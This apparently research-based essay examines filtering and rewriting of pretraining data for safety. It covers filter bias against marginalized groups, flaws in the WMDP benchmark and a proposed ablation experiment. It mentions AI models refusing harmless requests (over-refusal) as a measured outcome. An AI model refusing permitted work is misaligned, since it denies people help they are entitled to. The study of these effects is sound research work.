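The people who lose most may be those whose ordinary writing looks harmful to a classifier. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, which found that the banned-word list used to filter the C4 corpus removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language. Stranisci and colleagues write that the same study documented how such lists suppress harmless writing by queer people and sex educators, and they also cite Xu and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that filtering on identity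 terms can make a model work less well for the community those terms describe. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Welbl and colleagues on cultural bias in moderation and on how filtering can lower a dataset's quality.

Newer work suggests that the problem persists. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also reduced the already low visibility of groups vulnerable to discrimination in the data. The 2026 audit measured how often each system flags sentences that mention particular groups. The table gives the percentages for the systems with the clearest differences.

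| System | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual vocabulary | 76.8 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 47.3 |
| Llama Guard | 38.1 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 19.4 |
| MD-Judge | 48.1 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3 | 43.6 | 56.5 | 42.1 |

These percentages are so high because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't mean that a filter would remove three quarters of everything written about transgender people. The bias also depends heavily on the filter. The list of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences about Central Americans, while the two trained classifiers flagged 8.1 and 0.4 percent. The list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people. The researchers conclude that all the filters flag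 marginalized groups too often. That is broader than these figures support, but the case against the list of sexual vocabulary is strong.

These audits cover deletion and guardrails, so they don't measure how much rewriting would distort text. But the pipeline would use similar scores to choose what to send to the rewriting model. One sentence in the audit praises two film characters, including a drag queen who seems to be modeled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Automated systems flagged the sentence, but the annotators would have kept it. A rewriting model might turn it into an explanation of why the words it uses can hurt. A memoir passage in which the writer reclaims a slur would lose more, because the writer's attitude to the word is the point of the passage.

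Distortions in a rewritten corpus can also spread to other developers' models. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that someone who filters or manipulates publicly available data can influence those models without their developers knowing. It also cites reports that Chinese companies filter out text they consider politically problematic before training. Maini and colleagues have put their rewritten text online for anyone to use, which helps researchers but also lets any errors in it reach other models. A developer can repair its own model by pretraining it again on the original text, but it can't remove a published dataset from other people's corpora.

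### Rewriting too little

If the attitude threshold is too high, the pipeline leaves abuse in the corpus unchanged. Among sentences that passed all four filters Stranisci and colleagues tested, the guardrail MD-Judge flagged 2,948 for toxicity or harmful portrayals of groups.

This may be the least harmful of the four mistakes. In Maini's ablation, the model trained on raw text complied with harmful requests at a rate only 5.2 points higher than the model trained on rewritten text. The experiments with 4chan posts suggest that training on some raw abuse makes a model easier to correct later. Most of the harm would fall on the people the abuse targets and on users who encounter it without asking for it.

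Later safety training can repair some of the damage, but the repair doesn't always last. In Maini's experiments, it wore off when the researchers fine-tuned a conventional model on math. Similarly, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that fine-tuning image generators on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe output in every model, including those pretrained on filtered data. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data could therefore bring back some of the unsafe behavior without realizing it.

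### How test scores mislead

A developer could make any of these mistakes and still get reassuring scores. For example, O'Brien and colleagues gave three large models the four possible answers to each WMDP biology question without the question itself. The models chose correctly 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 percent of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 (1,273 / 4³) expected if they had guessed randomly and independently.

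Removing those 405 questions left 868 sounder ones. The table shows how the removal changed the measured effect of the filter that added a classifier in the annealing phase.

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 41.16% | 11.63 |
| The 405 that models could guess | 73.33% | 56.79% | 16.54 |
| The other 868 | 43.20% | 33.87% | 9.33 |

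The guessable questions make up less than a third of the test but account for about 45 percent of the overall drop. Guessing from the options probably requires some familiarity with biological vocabulary, which a filter takes away. The full test therefore overstates how much knowledge the filter removed.

The remaining 868 questions also contain clues. Llama 3.3, the best model at guessing, got about 696 of the 1,273 right without seeing the questions. Excluding the other 405, all of which it got right, leaves about 291 of 868, or 33.5 percent. The filtered model scored 33.87 percent on the same 868 when it could read the questions. Its score may therefore reflect hardly any real knowledge, and the cloze format is a better guide here.

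Even a perfect multiple-choice test would be weak evidence of how much a model could help a novice in practice. The test only requires the model to recognize the right answer, but a novice would need it to produce the answer, explain it, adapt it to the equipment at hand and notice when something has gone wrong. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP measures factual knowledge and not the ability to cause harm, which may also require working with images and using tools. The test could underestimate the help from a model that can find and summarize the right document, or overestimate the help from one whose advice no beginner could follow.

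### Checks before training

A developer can find many misplaced passages before training by having people read both the text the pipeline removes and the text it keeps. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, checked a filter for hateful text this way. They wrote sentences typical of the views they wanted to remove, and a language model estimated how likely each sentence was to follow the opening of each document. Documents that made such a sentence likely were candidates for removal. Eleven colleagues labeled samples of both the removed and the kept text.

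Of the documents marked for removal, 9.43 percent were harmful, 5.86 percent explained harmful views or argued against them, and 83.16 percent were harmless. Only 0.66 percent of the remaining documents were harmful, but that group was much larger. The final filter removed 3.7 percent of the corpus. If the same percentages held throughout, then out of every 10,000 documents the filter would remove 35 harmful ones and keep 64. People who read only the removed text would have seen the documents removed by mistake but none of the harmful ones the filter kept.

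Reading a random sample of the kept documents works for finding hateful text, which is fairly common, but not for finding hazardous technical detail, which is rarer. A reviewer who reads n kept documents and finds nothing hazardous can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true share of hazardous documents is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean documents, the share could still be 0.1 percent, or about 400,000 documents in a corpus the size of O'Brien's. Reviewers should therefore read mostly text that scored just below the deletion threshold, or that contained a single listed term when the filter required two.

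A developer could also measure misses by planting documents whose correct treatment is known. It could take papers containing proxy knowledge, rewrite some as forum posts and translate others, then count how many of each kind the pipeline catches. It could plant harmless medical text to measure false alarms. These tests matter most for languages other than English, because O'Brien's classifier was trained only on English and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists filtering across languages as an unsolved problem.

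*Data Caricatures* tested 16 automated filters for dialect bias by comparing their scores on African American Language and White Mainstream English from the same web corpus. It then repeated the test on African American Language from other sources, because a filter may treat song lyrics and social media posts differently from web pages. A developer could run the attitude classifier on similar matched sets and, if it sends far more of one dialect to the rewriting model, raise its threshold or retrain it.

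An audit by source can show reviewers where to look. In O'Brien's annealing data, most of the documents removed were scientific papers. The keyword list and the classifier mostly agreed about the papers and the web pages, but often disagreed about posts from StackExchange, the question-and-answer network. Reviewers could start with such disagreements, though these don't show which tier was right. Maini and colleagues suggest that developers publish a "data safety report card" with each dataset, giving the distribution of safety scores and the frequency of phrases from 14 categories of harm. A developer could add the share of text deleted and rewritten for each source and language. Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons now, because model cards often leave out how much text the developer filtered.

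Annotators should also label the same borderline passages independently. The percentage on which they agree can mislead, because most text is easy. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each gave out labels at random in their usual proportions. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two linguistics students decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences. They agreed on 85 percent, but kappa was only 0.46. That implies a chance agreement of about 72 percent, since both students wanted to keep most sentences. Low agreement on borderline passages means that the rules need more work, because a classifier can't learn a line that its teachers don't share.

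The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters flagged. This overstates how often the filters were wrong, because the researchers chose mostly sentences on which the systems disagreed. Their questions would still be useful to a developer. They asked what harm might follow from keeping a sentence and what harm might follow from removing it, rather than whether it was toxic. For a passage from a vaccine paper, the two answers would show whether annotators disagree about the danger or about the value of the science.

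### An experiment to find the boundary

To measure how a boundary affects a trained model, a developer has to train otherwise identical models on differently treated versions of the same corpus. None of these checks measure that effect. WMDP's proxy biology could stand in for the hazardous core, so that nobody has to handle or publish dangerous material.

| Model | Proxy biology | Harmful text without technical detail |
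|---|---|---|
| Raw | Keep | Keep |
| Deletion of the core only | Delete | Keep |
| All deleted | Delete | Delete |
| All rewritten | Rewrite | Rewrite |
| Hybrid, narrow boundary | Delete the clearest passages | Rewrite |
| Hybrid, middle boundary | Delete probable passages too | Rewrite |
| Hybrid, wide boundary | Delete any passage with two listed terms | Rewrite |

O'Brien's public filters could supply the boundaries, after some adaptation to cut passages instead of whole documents.

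To measure the effect of filtering, developers need a comparison model trained on the unfiltered data. Maiwald and colleagues mention Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, among other organisms. Other researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Because Evo 2 has no unfiltered version, nobody knows how much the filter had reduced these abilities.

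The "all deleted" model needs an independent check, because the classifier that cleaned its corpus may have missed hazardous text. *No Safe Dose* reports that when an image model was pretrained only on real images that a filter had found safe, 23.1 percent of its output was still unsafe. A second classifier should therefore score every version of the corpus.

Every model should train on the same number of tokens and get the same safety training afterward. The models without rewritten text should also get an equal amount of synthetic text on harmless subjects. Otherwise a hybrid model might do better only because synthetic prose is cleaner than web text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* attributes some of its capability gains to this difference in quality.

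The researchers would then measure four things:

- **Proxy knowledge**, with the 868 questions and the cloze format, before and after retraining on biology papers.
- **Nearby science**, including the virology and medical genetics questions that O'Brien's team left out.
- **Harmful compliance**, right after safety training and again after fine-tuning on something harmless.
- **Needless refusal**, with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

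A few questions about names, dates and places in the rewritten documents would show whether rewriting had erased the historical record.

If the hybrid models know as little proxy biology as the "all deleted" model and comply with harmful requests as rarely as the "all rewritten" one, the pipeline works as its supporters hope. If deleting only the core does just as well, rewriting isn't worth doing. If proxy knowledge falls only at the wide boundary, and virology scores fall with it, a narrow core isn't enough, at least for this kind of knowledge.

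The test sets must be large enough to show these differences. O'Brien's team tested compliance with 250 harmful requests. If a model complies with 30 percent of them, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 250), or 2.9 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is 4.1 points. A gap of 5.2 points, like the one in Maini's ablation, could easily be chance. With 2,000 requests per model, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.4 points. Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs on the same data can give different results.

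*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments with pretraining data can be expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback. In O'Brien's project, one 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs, and the compute contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, one run costs about $39,000. Seven models with three runs each would cost about $820,000, not counting the cost of rewriting the data.

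Using models of 1.7 billion parameters would reduce the cost to about $200,000, but models that small may learn so little proxy biology that a filter has almost nothing to remove. A sensible compromise would be to compare all seven versions at the small size for compliance and refusal, then train the raw, "all deleted" and hybrid models at the larger size to measure knowledge.

The ablation by Maini and colleagues comes closest to this design, but they did not separate technical detail from other harm or test for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues varied the width of the filter without rewriting anything, and *Beyond Safe Data* compared filtering with rewriting without combining them.

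Maini and colleagues also tested for needless refusal, using 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The researchers report that their method made the model more helpful on these requests, but in the introduction they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal". They tested the finished recipe, not each mixture of text, so their results don't show whether rewriting itself makes a model refuse more or less.
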